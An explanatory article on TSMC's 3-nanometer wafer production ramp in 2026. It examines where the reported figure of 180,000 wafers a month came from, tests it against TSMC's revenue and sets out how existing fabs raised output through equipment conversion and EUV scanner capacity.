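# TSMC's accelerated 3-nanometer production ramp in 2026

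## What is a 3-nanometer wafer, and what does it mean to ramp production?

A 3-nanometer wafer is a silicon disc, 300 millimeters across, that holds chips made with the 3-nanometer generation of production technology. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has made these wafers in volume since late 2022. They supply the main processors for many high-end phones and a growing number of the chips that run artificial intelligence in data centers. To ramp production means to raise it from the first commercial wafers to full volume. In August 2026, journalists reported that TSMC was two to three months ahead of expectations in a ramp to about 180,000 of these wafers a month.

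TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips that its customers design. Nvidia and AMD, for example, design processors but own no chip factories. TSMC has sold no chips under its own name since it was founded in 1987, so that it never competes with its customers. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, and three quarters of its revenue came from companies based in North America. TSMC uses largely the same machines for all customers that choose the same generation of technology, so extra wafers for one of them have to come from new equipment, better use of existing equipment, or another customer's share.

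### From a design to a wafer

The customer's engineers design a chip with commercial software and a process design kit from TSMC, which describes how the transistors of a given process behave and what patterns the factory can print. They can also license ready-made blocks, such as memory interfaces. TSMC counted around 93,000 titles in its catalog by 2025. When the design is complete, the customer sends the files to TSMC, a step called tape-out. TSMC then makes the masks, which are plates that each carry a pattern for one layer of the chip.

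In a chip factory, or fab, machines build chips on a blank wafer layer by layer. One machine lays down a thin film, and another coats it with a light-sensitive resist. A scanner projects a mask's pattern onto the resist, repeating it across the wafer until every chip has a copy. Other machines etch the pattern into the film, clean the wafer and measure the result, and the process repeats with the next mask. The transistors are built first, then the metal wiring that connects them is added on top. Finally, test machines probe each chip, and a saw cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies.

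The finest layers need an EUV scanner, which uses extreme ultraviolet light because its short wavelength allows smaller patterns than older scanners can print. How many wafers a fab can process depends heavily on how many times each wafer must pass through these scanners. In October 2021, before 3-nanometer production began, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* that ten scanners costing $150 million each could handle about 15,000 wafers a month, assuming 30 to 35 EUV exposures per wafer. An analyst in AnandTech's *TSMC's 3nm Journey* later gave lower counts of up to 25 EUV layers for the first version of the process and up to 19 for its successor, with one exposure per layer. At 19 exposures, the same ten scanners could handle roughly 24,000 to 28,000 wafers a month, if nothing else in the fab limits production.

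"3-nanometer" is the name of a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology, and no part of the chip measures 3 nanometers. Node names once gave the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off, but they stopped matching it years ago. At the 3-nanometer node, neighboring gates are about 48 nanometers apart and the finest metal lines about 24. A lower number still means a later generation with denser circuits, but each manufacturer picks its own labels. Samsung's "3-nanometer" process, for example, uses transistors with a different structure from TSMC's.

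### The 3-nanometer family

TSMC's 3-nanometer node (N3) follows the 5-nanometer node (N5), which entered volume production in 2020, and precedes the 2-nanometer node (N2). In 2021 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said N3 was three to four months behind the pace of N5 because of the complexity of the process and of customers' designs. TSMC (2022) announced volume production on December 29, 2022, at a ceremony at Fab 18 in the Southern Taiwan Science Park. The company advertised that N3 would fit up to 1.6 times as many logic circuits in the same area as N5 and use 30 to 35 percent less power at the same speed.

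Few customers wanted the first version. SemiAnalysis later described it as expensive, difficult to manufacture without defects, and too small an improvement to justify the price for most buyers. The analyst in AnandTech's article regarded it as largely limited to Apple. TSMC responded with N3E, which is less dense but uses a simpler process. Its on-chip memory cells are no smaller than those of N5, so a whole chip shrinks less than its logic does. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* gives the advertised density as 1.3 times that of N5 for a chip that is half logic, with memory and analog circuits making up the rest.

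TSMC's annual report for 2024 dates the start of N3E to the fourth quarter of 2023, and the later variants build on it.

| Variant | Volume production | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| N3 | Fourth quarter of 2022 | First version, with up to 25 EUV layers |
| N3E | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Up to 19 EUV layers; simpler and slightly less dense |
| N3P | Second half of 2024 | About 4 percent denser than N3E, and 5 percent faster or 5 to 10 percent lower in power |
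| N3X | 2025 | Higher clock speeds for high-performance computing |
| N3C | Expected in 2026 | Compact, cheaper version that builds on N3P |

Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the whole 3-nanometer family brought in 30 percent of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 33 percent for 5-nanometer and 3 percent for 2-nanometer.

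### Capacity, wafer starts, finished wafers and working dies

In news reports, "output" can mean any of four quantities. Capacity is the number of wafers the installed equipment could process in a month. Wafer starts are the wafers that enter production in a month. Finished wafers come out months later, in slightly smaller numbers because a few break or fail inspection. Working dies are the chips on those wafers that pass their tests.

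Capacity can be much larger than shipments. TSMC reported annual capacity of more than 17 million 300-millimeter-equivalent wafers across all nodes in 2025. TSMC (2026) told shareholders the following June that it had shipped 15.0 million, so capacity exceeded shipments by more than 13 percent. Idle equipment on older nodes probably explains much of the difference, so the gap may well be smaller at 3 nanometers, where demand is strong.

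TSMC adds capacity in large steps because it builds its big fabs in sections called phases, each with its own cleanroom, the dust-free hall that houses the machines. Each of Fab 18's eight phases has 58,000 square meters of cleanroom, about double the size of a standard logic fab. Global Semi Research, an independent newsletter, equates one phase with 25,000 wafers a month. This is a rule of thumb, and the actual number depends on the node and on how much equipment TSMC has installed. On its website, TSMC groups fabs by capacity into those making about 10,000, about 25,000 and more than 100,000 wafers a month, and says the largest ramp fastest.

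Yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, determines how many chips the customer gets. In the simplest textbook model, defects fall on the wafer at random, and a die works only if none lands on it. The yield is then

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area. Take 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a figure chosen only for illustration. A phone processor of 1 square centimeter would have a yield of about 90 percent, and a large AI processor of 8 square centimeters about 45 percent. Some 60 dies of the larger size fit on a wafer, so 27 would work. If engineers halved the number of defects, the yield would rise to 67 percent and the wafer would carry 40 working dies, half as many again without a single additional wafer. Real designs do better than the formula, because designers include spare circuits and can often still sell a die that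 has one fault. But the effect of size remains, and it is why a count of wafers says little about a count of chips unless the yield and the size of the die are also known.

### From start to shipment

A wafer's cycle time is the time from its start to its completion. In 2021, SemiAnalysis put it at about three months for N5 and called it "much higher" for the original version of N3, without giving a number. N3E has fewer layers, so it should take less time than the original. Four months is only an assumption, but a reasonable one for a worked example.

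On that assumption, a wafer that enters the fab at the beginning of August 2026 moves from machine to machine, often waiting in line for the next one, and comes out at the beginning of December. TSMC books revenue when it ships the product, so this wafer counts toward fourth-quarter revenue even though most of its early layers were added in the third quarter. A wafer that starts in mid-September ships in mid-January and counts toward 2027 revenue.

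The same delay applies to a whole ramp. Suppose a fab that has been starting 100,000 wafers a month raises that to 120,000 at the beginning of August. It still finishes 100,000 a month until December. Meanwhile, the number of unfinished wafers in the fab climbs from 400,000 to 480,000, and TSMC has to pay for the extra materials and machine time before it can bill customers for the additional wafers.

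Wei described this lag in October 2021, when he told analysts that 3-nanometer mass production would start in the second half of 2022 but would bring in revenue only in the first quarter of 2023 because of the long cycle time. The following year, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Outlines 3nm Roadmap* still listed the start of N3 production for 2022 and the first deliveries for 2023.

More recently, volume production at the 2-nanometer node began in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025), but the node still made up only 3 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Over that quarter, TSMC's inventory rose by 7 days to 87 days, which Huang attributed mainly to the 2-nanometer ramp. Unfinished wafers count as inventory, so inventory rises as a production line fills. The low revenue share reflects the small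 early volumes at a new node as well as the cycle time.

All of this applies to a fab that already has its equipment. Bringing a new technology to high-volume production takes far longer. TSMC's chief executive said in July 2026 that it takes more than five years to develop the technology and the product, prepare the capacity and complete the ramp.

After the wafer is finished, an AI accelerator (a chip for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU) still has to be packaged with memory. Its processor dies need stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside them, because ordinary memory cannot supply data as fast as the dies can process it. Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory into one unit, and TSMC's main method for AI accelerators is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). A shortage of packaging or memory can therefore delay accelerators even when there are enough 3-nanometer wafers.

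## What was reported in August 2026, and how reliable is the figure of 180,000 wafers?

The figure of 180,000 wafers a month comes from Economic Daily News, a business newspaper in Taiwan, which attributed it to unnamed sources. TSMC has not published it. Later articles credited the number to the research firm TrendForce or to Wedbush, an American investment firm, but TrendForce only summarized the newspaper, and Wedbush probably relied on it too. TSMC's accounts show that its 3-nanometer business grew very fast in 2026. They are consistent with roughly this monthly volume, but are not precise enough to distinguish 150,000 wafers from 180,000.

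### The newspaper's claims

The report reached readers outside Taiwan mainly through TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026), an English summary dated August 3. According to the newspaper's sources, TSMC raised its 3-nanometer wafer starts to nearly 150,000 a month in the first half of 2026 and could reach 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter, two to three months ahead of "market expectations". The sources attributed the increase to strong orders from major customers, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

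The same sources put 2-nanometer production at 50,000 to 60,000 wafer starts a month in the first half of the year, more than 80,000 by early in the fourth quarter and nearly 100,000 by the end of the year. The newspaper added the figures for the two nodes and got a total of more than 260,000 wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter.

These figures are mostly counts of wafers entering production. With the four-month cycle time assumed earlier, wafers started in early October would be finished in early February. So even if the sources were right, TSMC's monthly output would not reach 180,000 finished wafers before 2027.

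A lead of two to three months also adds little to TSMC's output in 2026. If starts climb evenly from 150,000 a month at the end of June to 180,000 at the end of December, TSMC starts 990,000 wafers in the second half of the year. If they climb evenly to 180,000 by the beginning of October and then stay level, it starts 1,035,000, or 45,000 more. A two-month lead adds 30,000. But only wafers started by the end of August are finished before the new year, and the faster ramp adds at most 10,000 of those.

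Some of what the newspaper printed comes from TSMC, including the plan for three more 3-nanometer fabs and the conversion of 5-nanometer equipment. Wei had covered both on the TSMC earnings call of July 16, but his prepared remarks on 3-nanometer expansion gave no wafer figure. The company tends to publish growth rates instead. At a symposium earlier in the year, it told customers that first-year output at 2 nanometers would be 45 percent higher than first-year output at 3 nanometers had been in 2023, and that 2-nanometer capacity would grow by 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028. Converting these percentages into wafers requires a starting number, which the press gets from unnamed people.

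Economic Daily News cited supply chain sources when it wrote about 3-nanometer capacity in April, which usually means people at companies that sell TSMC equipment, materials or services. A supplier knows its own deliveries and often has a forecast from TSMC of what it will need to deliver next, but it has to estimate the total number of wafers from that. Suppliers may also gain from news of a large expansion, since investors read it as a sign of future orders.

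### Whether Wedbush had evidence of its own

Three days after TrendForce's summary, TMTPost's *台积电3纳米制程产能有望加速，Q4或可冲击18万片* (2026), a short item on a Chinese technology news site, attributed the news of the acceleration to a new Wedbush analysis. Its figures match TrendForce's, with 3-nanometer starts reaching 180,000 early in the fourth quarter, two to three months sooner than expected, and 2-nanometer starts rising from 50,000–60,000 in the first half to more than 80,000 and then nearly 100,000. It lists the same three customers in the same order and, like TrendForce, attributes the explanation about their orders to unnamed people "familiar with the matter".

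An analyst who had questioned suppliers independently would probably have arrived at a different number for at least one of the two nodes. Wedbush's analyst, Matt Bryson, was much more likely passing on the newspaper's figures to clients and commenting on them. Bryson may have checked them with contacts first. The figures are slightly more credible because someone who follows the company professionally thought them worth repeating, but nothing in the published accounts of the analysis points to separate evidence.

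Other outlets nevertheless treated it as confirmation. Design & Reuse's *TSMC Accelerates 3nm Output Months Early; 1.4nm Factory Beats Schedule* carries the opening of a TechTimes article in which Mark Rutherford wrote that Bryson and TrendForce had both "confirmed" the news. TrendForce had not confirmed it. Its summary ends by attributing the information to Economic Daily News and another paper, Commercial Times. According to the same page, the news desk works independently of the firm's research team, so TrendForce's analysts did not vouch for the figure.

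In September, the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times reported that TSMC would raise 3-nanometer wafer starts from 150,000 to 180,000 a month, citing Wedbush (TrendForce, 2026). A rival Taiwanese newspaper had earlier attributed the claim to anonymous sources. Its reappearance as a forecast by a named American firm most likely reflected no new information.

One version contains more than the original. Kim (2026), in *TSMC, 올해 4분기 3나노 생산량 18만장 예상…엔비디아 등 주문 수요 영향*, relayed a report from China Times and other Taiwanese media that also put 3-nanometer production at 180,000 wafers a month in the fourth quarter. The report's sources predicted that this would rise to between 220,000 and 250,000 once the planned new fabs are running, and that 2-nanometer production would reach 180,000 a month by 2028. So China Times, which belongs to the same media group as Commercial Times, may have had its own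 sources.

But that version gives a combined total of 250,000 wafers a month for the two nodes at the end of 2026, although its separate figures of 180,000 and 100,000 add up to 280,000. The 2028 figure for 2 nanometers could also come from a simple calculation, since applying TSMC's growth rate of 70 percent twice to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 gives about 173,000. Commercial Times based its 2028 forecast of more than 400,000 wafers a month at the two nodes together on TSMC's growth guidance and market estimates. Some of the long-range figures are thus extrapolations, and readers of the news reports cannot easily tell which.

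### Ahead of whose expectations?

TSMC never announced a date for reaching 180,000 wafers, so it cannot be ahead of its own published schedule. Several retellings implied otherwise. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) said the company would meet its "year-end target" ahead of schedule, "potentially as early as the fourth quarter". The year ends in the fourth quarter, so the sentence doesn't explain what had sped up. Rutherford described TSMC as ahead of "its original schedule" and presented the forecast as a milestone the company had reached that week.

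The most likely baseline is an earlier story in the same newspaper, Economic Daily News. According to TrendForce's April 27 summary, *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026), supply chain sources had told the newspaper that TSMC's 3-nanometer fabs in Taiwan would reach 180,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, rather than the 150,000 they had originally expected. Two to three months before the end of December falls between the end of September and the end of October, which matches "early in the fourth quarter."

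If this is right, only the date changed in August. The April revision was much larger, with the sources adding 30,000 wafers a month to their forecast. TSMC was ahead of what anonymous suppliers had expected in spring, but the same newspaper reported both the expectation and the improvement. The comparison is still informative, because one newspaper talking to similar sources twice is likely to define its terms in a similar way both times, but it doesn't show whether the figure of 180,000 wafers is correct.

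### The earlier figures

Press estimates of 3-nanometer volume go back well before April. In November 2025, Wccftech (2025) cited a Commercial Times report that TSMC was producing 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024. That same month, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Taiwan, TechNode relayed a report from Icsmart, a Chinese semiconductor news site, that TSMC had decided to raise monthly production at its main 3-nanometer site from 100,000 to 160,000 wafers. More than half of the increase was reportedly for Nvidia. The article called this a 50 percent increase, but those figures give 60 percent. A 50 percent rise to 160,000 would start from about 107,000, so the actual starting point was probably between 100,000 and 110,000.

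In the April story, Economic Daily News put monthly output at the end of 2025 at 120,000 to 130,000 wafers. Retellings soon distorted this figure too. Mujtaba (2026), in *TSMC 3nm & 2nm Wafer Output To Be Boosted By 20%*, wrote that TSMC was already producing around 150,000 wafers a month, but the newspaper passage quoted later in that article gives 150,000 as the capacity originally planned for the end of 2026.

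In June, TechNode (2026), again relaying Icsmart, reported that TSMC had brought 3-nanometer capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. A Wccftech headline described the higher number as wafer supply.

| Reported in | Origin | 3-nanometer wafers a month | Described as |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Commercial Times | 100,000 at the end of 2024 | Production |
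| November 2025 | Icsmart | From 100,000 to 160,000, no date given | Production |
| April 2026 | Economic Daily News | 120,000 to 130,000 at the end of 2025 | Output |
| April 2026 | Economic Daily News | 180,000 by the end of 2026, raised from 150,000 | Capacity |
| June 2026 | Icsmart | 160,000 to 175,000 in the second quarter | Capacity |
| August 2026 | Economic Daily News | Nearly 150,000 in the first half | Wafer starts |
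| August 2026 | Economic Daily News | 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter | Wafer starts |
| August 2026 | China Times | 220,000 to 250,000 once the new fabs are running | Production |

The June figure is hard to reconcile with the August ones. If TSMC could already process 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, reaching 180,000 by October would be an increase of only about 3 percent, which would hardly be newsworthy.

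The June and August figures may differ because the first refers to capacity and the second to wafer starts. S&P Global (2026) put the utilization of TSMC's fabs at 96.6 percent in the second quarter. At that rate, capacity of 160,000 wafers a month would allow about 155,000 starts, which is close enough to "nearly 150,000" for estimates of this kind. Capacity of 175,000 would allow 169,000, which is too many. The utilization figure is a company-wide average, but there is little reason to think that 3-nanometer machines in particular stood idle. In September, TrendForce (2026) described the node as fully booked in the second quarter.

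Timing could also explain the difference. If wafer starts rose steadily from 125,000 a month in January to 165,000 in June, they would average 145,000 over the half year, which a journalist could fairly describe as nearly 150,000. But the newspaper wrote of an increase *to* nearly 150,000, which sounds like the level at the end of the period.

Shared equipment may explain more of the difference between the figures. TSMC moves work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines, so an estimate based on every machine that could process 3-nanometer wafers will be higher than a count of the wafers themselves. Including newly installed machines that engineers have not yet cleared for production also raises the estimate. These explanations could all be partly true, but it is equally possible that one of the figures is wrong. TSMC has published nothing that settles the question.

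Forecasts for TSMC's newer 2-nanometer node offer a small test of how accurate such estimates are. In 2025 the trade publication DigiTimes estimated that 2-nanometer capacity would reach 45,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, and Wccftech reported a goal of 50,000 by the end of the year. Economic Daily News later reported that 30,000 to 40,000 wafers a month were actually entering production at the end of 2025, which is 11 to 40 percent below the DigiTimes estimate, depending on which ends of the ranges are compared. Part of the gap may again be the difference between capacity and wafer starts, and a node's output is harder to predict in its first year than in its fourth. Still, 150,000 wafers is 17 percent below 180,000, so an error of that size would be well within the range seen for 2-nanometer.

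### A check against TSMC's revenue

TSMC does publish its revenue each quarter and the share of wafer revenue that each node brings in. Together with an assumed number of wafers, these give an upper limit for the average price of a 3-nanometer wafer:

P = R × s / (3 × W)

Here R is the quarter's revenue, s is the node's share of that revenue, and W is the number of wafers shipped per month. If the resulting price is absurd, the assumed number of wafers is wrong.

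TSMC reported revenue of $33.10 billion for the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) and $33.73 billion for the fourth (TSMC, 2026). SemiWiki (2026) reproduced the company's statement for the first quarter of 2026, which includes the 3-nanometer share. Revenue for that quarter can be calculated from the 12.0 percent growth that TSMC (2026) announced for the second quarter. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (Zheng, 2026) reports the results for the third quarter of 2026.

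| Quarter | Revenue | 3-nanometer share of wafer revenue | 3-nanometer revenue, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $33.1 billion | 23% | $7.6 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $33.7 billion | 28% | $9.4 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $35.9 billion | 25% | $9.0 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $40.2 billion | 30% | $12.1 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $46.7 billion | 33% | $15.4 billion |

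By this measure, TSMC's 3-nanometer revenue doubled within a year. No plausible price increase explains all of that, so the number of wafers must have gone up a lot. S&P Global provides more direct evidence for the second quarter of 2026. It found that TSMC shipped 4.8 percent more wafers than analysts had expected, at a lower average price than expected, and concluded that volume was the main reason for the strong results. S&P Global's findings cover all nodes together.

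The amounts in the last column are upper limits because TSMC gives the share as a percentage of *wafer* revenue, while total revenue also includes items such as packaging, testing and masks. If wafers made up 85 percent of total revenue, a number chosen only for illustration, every price would be 15 percent lower. The next table shows both versions.

| Wafers shipped per month | Second quarter, upper limit | Second quarter, wafers at 85% of revenue | Third quarter, upper limit | Third quarter, wafers at 85% of revenue |
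|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | $30,900 | $26,300 | $39,500 | $33,600 |
| 150,000 | $26,800 | $22,800 | $34,300 | $29,100 |
| 175,000 | $23,000 | $19,500 | $29,400 | $25,000 |
| 180,000 | $22,300 | $19,000 | $28,600 | $24,300 |

TSMC does not publish its prices, so the comparison relies on outside estimates. DigiTimes put the price of a 2-nanometer wafer at about $30,000 in 2025, in the same estimate that Wccftech relayed. A 3-nanometer wafer should cost less, since the technology is older and less dense.

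By this measure, the second-quarter figures rule out very little. At 150,000 wafers a month, the price would be $22,800 to $26,800, and at 175,000 it would be $19,500 to $23,000, all of which are believable. The third-quarter figures narrow the range more. At 150,000 wafers a month, the price would be $29,100 even after the deduction for packaging and other items, nearly as much as for the newer node. At 175,000 it would be $25,000. These prices suggest that TSMC's 3-nanometer shipments probably exceeded 150,000 wafers a month between July and September.

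Price increases weaken this conclusion. In June, TechNode reported that TSMC planned to charge up to 15 percent more for 3-nanometer wafers in the second half of the year. Revenue from 3-nanometer wafers rose by 28 percent from the second quarter to the third. TSMC would have needed to ship 28 percent more wafers if prices had stayed constant, but only 11 percent more if all customers had paid the full increase from July on. If the price was $25,000 per wafer in the second quarter and wafers made up 85 percent of revenue, TSMC shipped about 137,000 of them a month in that quarter and between 152,000 and 175,000 a month in the third. The published shares are rounded, which adds a few percent of uncertainty in each direction.

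On the same four-month assumption, the wafers TSMC shipped in the third quarter were started between March and May. A range of 152,000 to 175,000 for the spring comfortably fits the June capacity figure. It barely fits the August report's "nearly 150,000", and only if customers paid the full price increase. If anything, the newspaper's figure for the first half looks a little low.

Revenue from 3-nanometer chips is only a rough guide to capacity, because the two do not move closely together from one quarter to the next. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, 3-nanometer revenue fell by about 5 percent, although the press reported that capacity was rising all winter. TSMC's total shipments grew over the same period, from 3.96 million wafers (TSMC, *Quarterly Management Report*, 2026) to 4.17 million (TSMC, 2026). The mix of products may be one reason revenue fell, since orders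 for phone processors are seasonal and prices vary by customer and by variant of the node.

TSMC earned an average of about $8,600 per wafer in the first quarter. If it shipped 125,000 3-nanometer wafers a month, they made up 9 percent of all its wafers and 25 percent of its wafer revenue. An error of 30,000 wafers a month would change the 3-nanometer estimate by about a quarter, but it would be hard to detect in TSMC's total shipments because it is only about 2 percent of them.

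The same calculation can be done for 2 nanometers, which has a published price estimate and wafer figures from the same newspaper. In the second quarter of 2026, the node accounted for 3 percent of wafer revenue, or at most $1.2 billion. At $30,000 per wafer, that is about 13,000 wafers a month. But Economic Daily News reported that 30,000 to 40,000 wafers a month were entering production at the end of 2025, and most of those should have been finished by the second quarter. The figures are closer for the third quarter, where an 8 percent share comes to $3.7 billion, or about 42,000 wafers a month, compared with reported starts of 50,000 to 60,000 a month in the first half of the year.

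Some of this shortfall could arise even if the newspaper's figures are accurate. The cycle time of a new and more complex node is probably longer than four months. Early wafers also have lower yields, and TSMC may charge some customers less for them. But the newspaper's sources may also be describing what TSMC's equipment could produce, or what the company has told suppliers to prepare for, while actual production is lower. If that is true for 2 nanometers, it could also be true for 3, and the figure of 180,000 would then be closer to a measure of capacity than a count of wafers produced.

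### What has come out since August

TSMC had enough orders for 180,000 wafers. In mid-September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that 3-nanometer capacity was still short. Whether TSMC reached the number depended on equipment and on how the company divided it between nodes.

TSMC presented its third-quarter results on October 15, about when the August sources had expected the ramp to be complete. According to the transcript in *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026), Wei again described converting 5-nanometer equipment and working to get more wafers out of existing fabs, and again gave no wafer count in his prepared remarks. Huang reported that inventory had fallen by 5 days, to 82 days, mainly because TSMC had shipped more wafers. As of early December 2026, neither TSMC nor the press appears to have reported that 3-nanometer starts have reached 180,000 wafers a month.

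The company expects fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion, the midpoint of which is about 14 percent above third-quarter revenue. This forecast provides little information about October production, because most of the 3-nanometer wafers it covers entered production between June and August. Wafers from a ramp completed in early October would begin to ship in February 2027, and the second quarter of 2027 would be the first in which they made up all 3-nanometer shipments.

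Even those accounts may not settle the question. Under the same assumptions as before, 180,000 wafers a month would put the last column of the revenue table at about $15.9 billion if the price stays at $25,000, or $18.3 billion if it rises by 15 percent. TSMC's figure for the third quarter of 2026, $15.4 billion, is already just below that range. A firmer answer would require either a wafer count from TSMC or a reliable price for its 3-nanometer wafers.

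## How can output rise within months when a new fab takes years?

TSMC raised its 3-nanometer output in 2026 with buildings it already had. The company says it converted 5-nanometer equipment, got more wafers out of its machines, shared work among three nodes and tried to get new equipment sooner. According to an analyst account, TSMC was also still installing machines in the newest phases of Fab 18, which may have contributed the most. TSMC has not published how many wafers any of these methods added.

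TSMC could not have raised output within months by starting a new fab. Wei told analysts in April, on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp. To reach full volume by October 2026, a fab had to be started by October 2023 on the fastest schedule, or by October 2021 on the slowest. The three additional 3-nanometer fabs that Wei described on the same call will not start production until 2027 or later.

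The increase that the existing sites had to supply depends on the starting point. Economic Daily News put 3-nanometer output at 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, so reaching 180,000 would take another 50,000 to 60,000. *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (Global Semi Research, 2026) put capacity at more than 150,000 by then, which leaves less than 30,000. The newsletter drew on an interview with an industry expert that the research firm Third Bridge had published.

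| Method | What TSMC has said | What Global Semi Research adds |
|---|---|---|
| Filling existing phases | It is pulling forward the schedules of existing fabs | Phases 7 and 8 of Fab 18 are still ramping in 2026 |
| Converting 5-nanometer machines | Confirmed, first for Tainan and later for Taiwan | A related project at Fab 15 in central Taiwan could add 25,000 wafers a month |
| Raising output per machine | Confirmed for all locations | Nothing |
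| Sharing work among nodes | Confirmed for 7, 5 and 3 nanometers | Some orders have moved to Fab 15 |
| Getting equipment early | Confirmed as an effort, without dates or quantities | Nothing |

### Filling the remaining phases of Fab 18

The slowest part of making a new fab is constructing the building and its systems for filtered air, ultrapure water, gas and power. Once these are ready in one phase of a fab, TSMC can add machines in batches. Technicians connect each machine, calibrate it and run test wafers before they release it for production. Capacity can therefore rise month by month in a phase that TSMC started building years earlier.

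According to Global Semi Research, phases 7 and 8 of Fab 18 were the main source of growth in 2026. At 25,000 wafers a month each, they would add 50,000 when full. The newsletter forecasts that a later phase will take about a year to go from first production to full volume. If phases 7 and 8 started 2026 empty and filled steadily at that pace, they would have added about 37,500 wafers a month by early October.

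That would cover the whole increase if TSMC started from 150,000 wafers a month, but only 60 to 75 percent of it if TSMC started from the newspaper's lower figure. Both phases were probably partly full by January, since the newsletter describes their ramp as continuing. They would also have added only half as much if they took two years to fill, the slow end of Wei's range.

The newsletter's 3-nanometer total for Fab 18, 200,000 wafers a month, looks too high. It counts all eight phases at 25,000 wafers each, but the fab began as a 5-nanometer site and still has 5-nanometer lines. If three phases still made 5-nanometer wafers, the other five would supply only 125,000 at that rate. To reach 180,000, TSMC would have to get far more than 25,000 wafers out of each phase, convert much of the 5-nanometer equipment, or also make 3-nanometer wafers elsewhere.

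### Converting 5-nanometer machines

TSMC was converting equipment well before the 2026 shortage. On the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024), Huang described the conversion as an existing strategy to meet demand that the company expected to last several years.

Much of the equipment works for both the 5- and 3-nanometer nodes. A scanner projects whatever pattern is on the mask, and an etching machine runs whatever recipe the engineers load. Both nodes use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and both build FinFETs, transistors in which the current flows through a thin upright fin. The 2-nanometer node uses stacked horizontal sheets instead, so moving from 5 to 3 nanometers changes less of the process than moving from 3 to 2.

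A converted line still needs some new equipment. Wei said in 2021 that the 3-nanometer process required "many new pieces of equipment", according to SemiAnalysis, but TSMC has not listed them. In general, a manufacturer converting a line buys machines for steps that the old process lacked and upgrades those that are not precise enough for smaller patterns. Engineers then requalify the line by processing test wafers, measuring the width of the circuit lines, the thickness of the films and the number of defects, and checking that the finished transistors match those from an established line. The machines produce nothing TSMC can sell until this is done.

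The 5- and 3-nanometer fabs are also next to each other and all connected, which makes conversion much easier, Wei said in April 2024. Wafers can presumably travel to a converted machine next door, so TSMC does not have to move the machine. When an analyst asked whether TSMC might convert older nodes too, Wei said that not every node has this advantage.

Conversion was expensive at first. Huang expected it to lower gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 1 to 2 percentage points in the second half of 2024. TSMC's revenue in that half was roughly $50 billion, so the expected cost was roughly $500 million to $1 billion. *TSM Q2 2024 Earnings Call* (2024) again listed conversion among the costs holding down the third-quarter margin.

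By 2026, converting 5-nanometer machines to 3-nanometer production made more financial sense than it had before. TSMC expected the gross margin on 3-nanometer wafers to reach the company average in the second half of the year, so conversion would no longer move a machine to a node with below-average margins. The oldest 5-nanometer machines have also been in use since 2020, and TSMC appears to depreciate its equipment over about five years, so these machines would add little or no depreciation to the cost of a 3-nanometer wafer.

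Global Semi Research describes a different kind of conversion at Fab 15, which makes 5-, 6- and 7-nanometer wafers in the Central Taiwan Science Park. TSMC is reportedly clearing part of a cleanroom there and installing 3-nanometer equipment, which saves the time needed to construct a building and hire a new workforce. The newsletter expected the project to add 25,000 wafers a month within a year, but it counts those wafers both in its high estimate for the end of 2026 and in its growth figure for 2027. Fab 15 may therefore have contributed little by October.

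TSMC has not confirmed the project. In April, it said its conversion work was in Tainan, where Fab 18 is located, but in July it mentioned only Taiwan. The broader wording would fit a second site, but it could just as easily be a change of phrasing.

### How many EUV scanners would 30,000 more wafers need?

EUV scanners are a useful check on how much equipment an increase requires, because they are among the most expensive machines in a fab and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. The number needed is

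N = W × E / T

where W is the number of additional wafers a month, E the number of EUV exposures per wafer, and T the number of exposures that one scanner can complete in a month.

The 2021 SemiAnalysis estimate can be used to calculate T, the number of exposures one scanner completes. At 1,500 wafers a month and 30 to 35 exposures per wafer, T is 45,000 to 52,500 exposures a month, or an average of 63 to 73 an hour counting downtime. On the same assumptions, 30,000 more wafers a month would need 20 more scanners, at a cost of $3 billion at the price used in the estimate.

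The estimate is too high for TSMC's current wafers. The later layer counts in AnandTech's article are lower, especially for N3E, and N3P should be similar to N3E. Newer scanners also print more wafers an hour. The last row of the table assumes they are a third faster, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Assumptions | Exposures per wafer | Scanners for 30,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from 2021 | 30 to 35 | 20 |
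| First version of N3, later layer count | 25 | 15 to 17 |
| N3E | 19 | 11 to 13 |
| N3E, with scanners a third faster | 19 | 9 or 10 |

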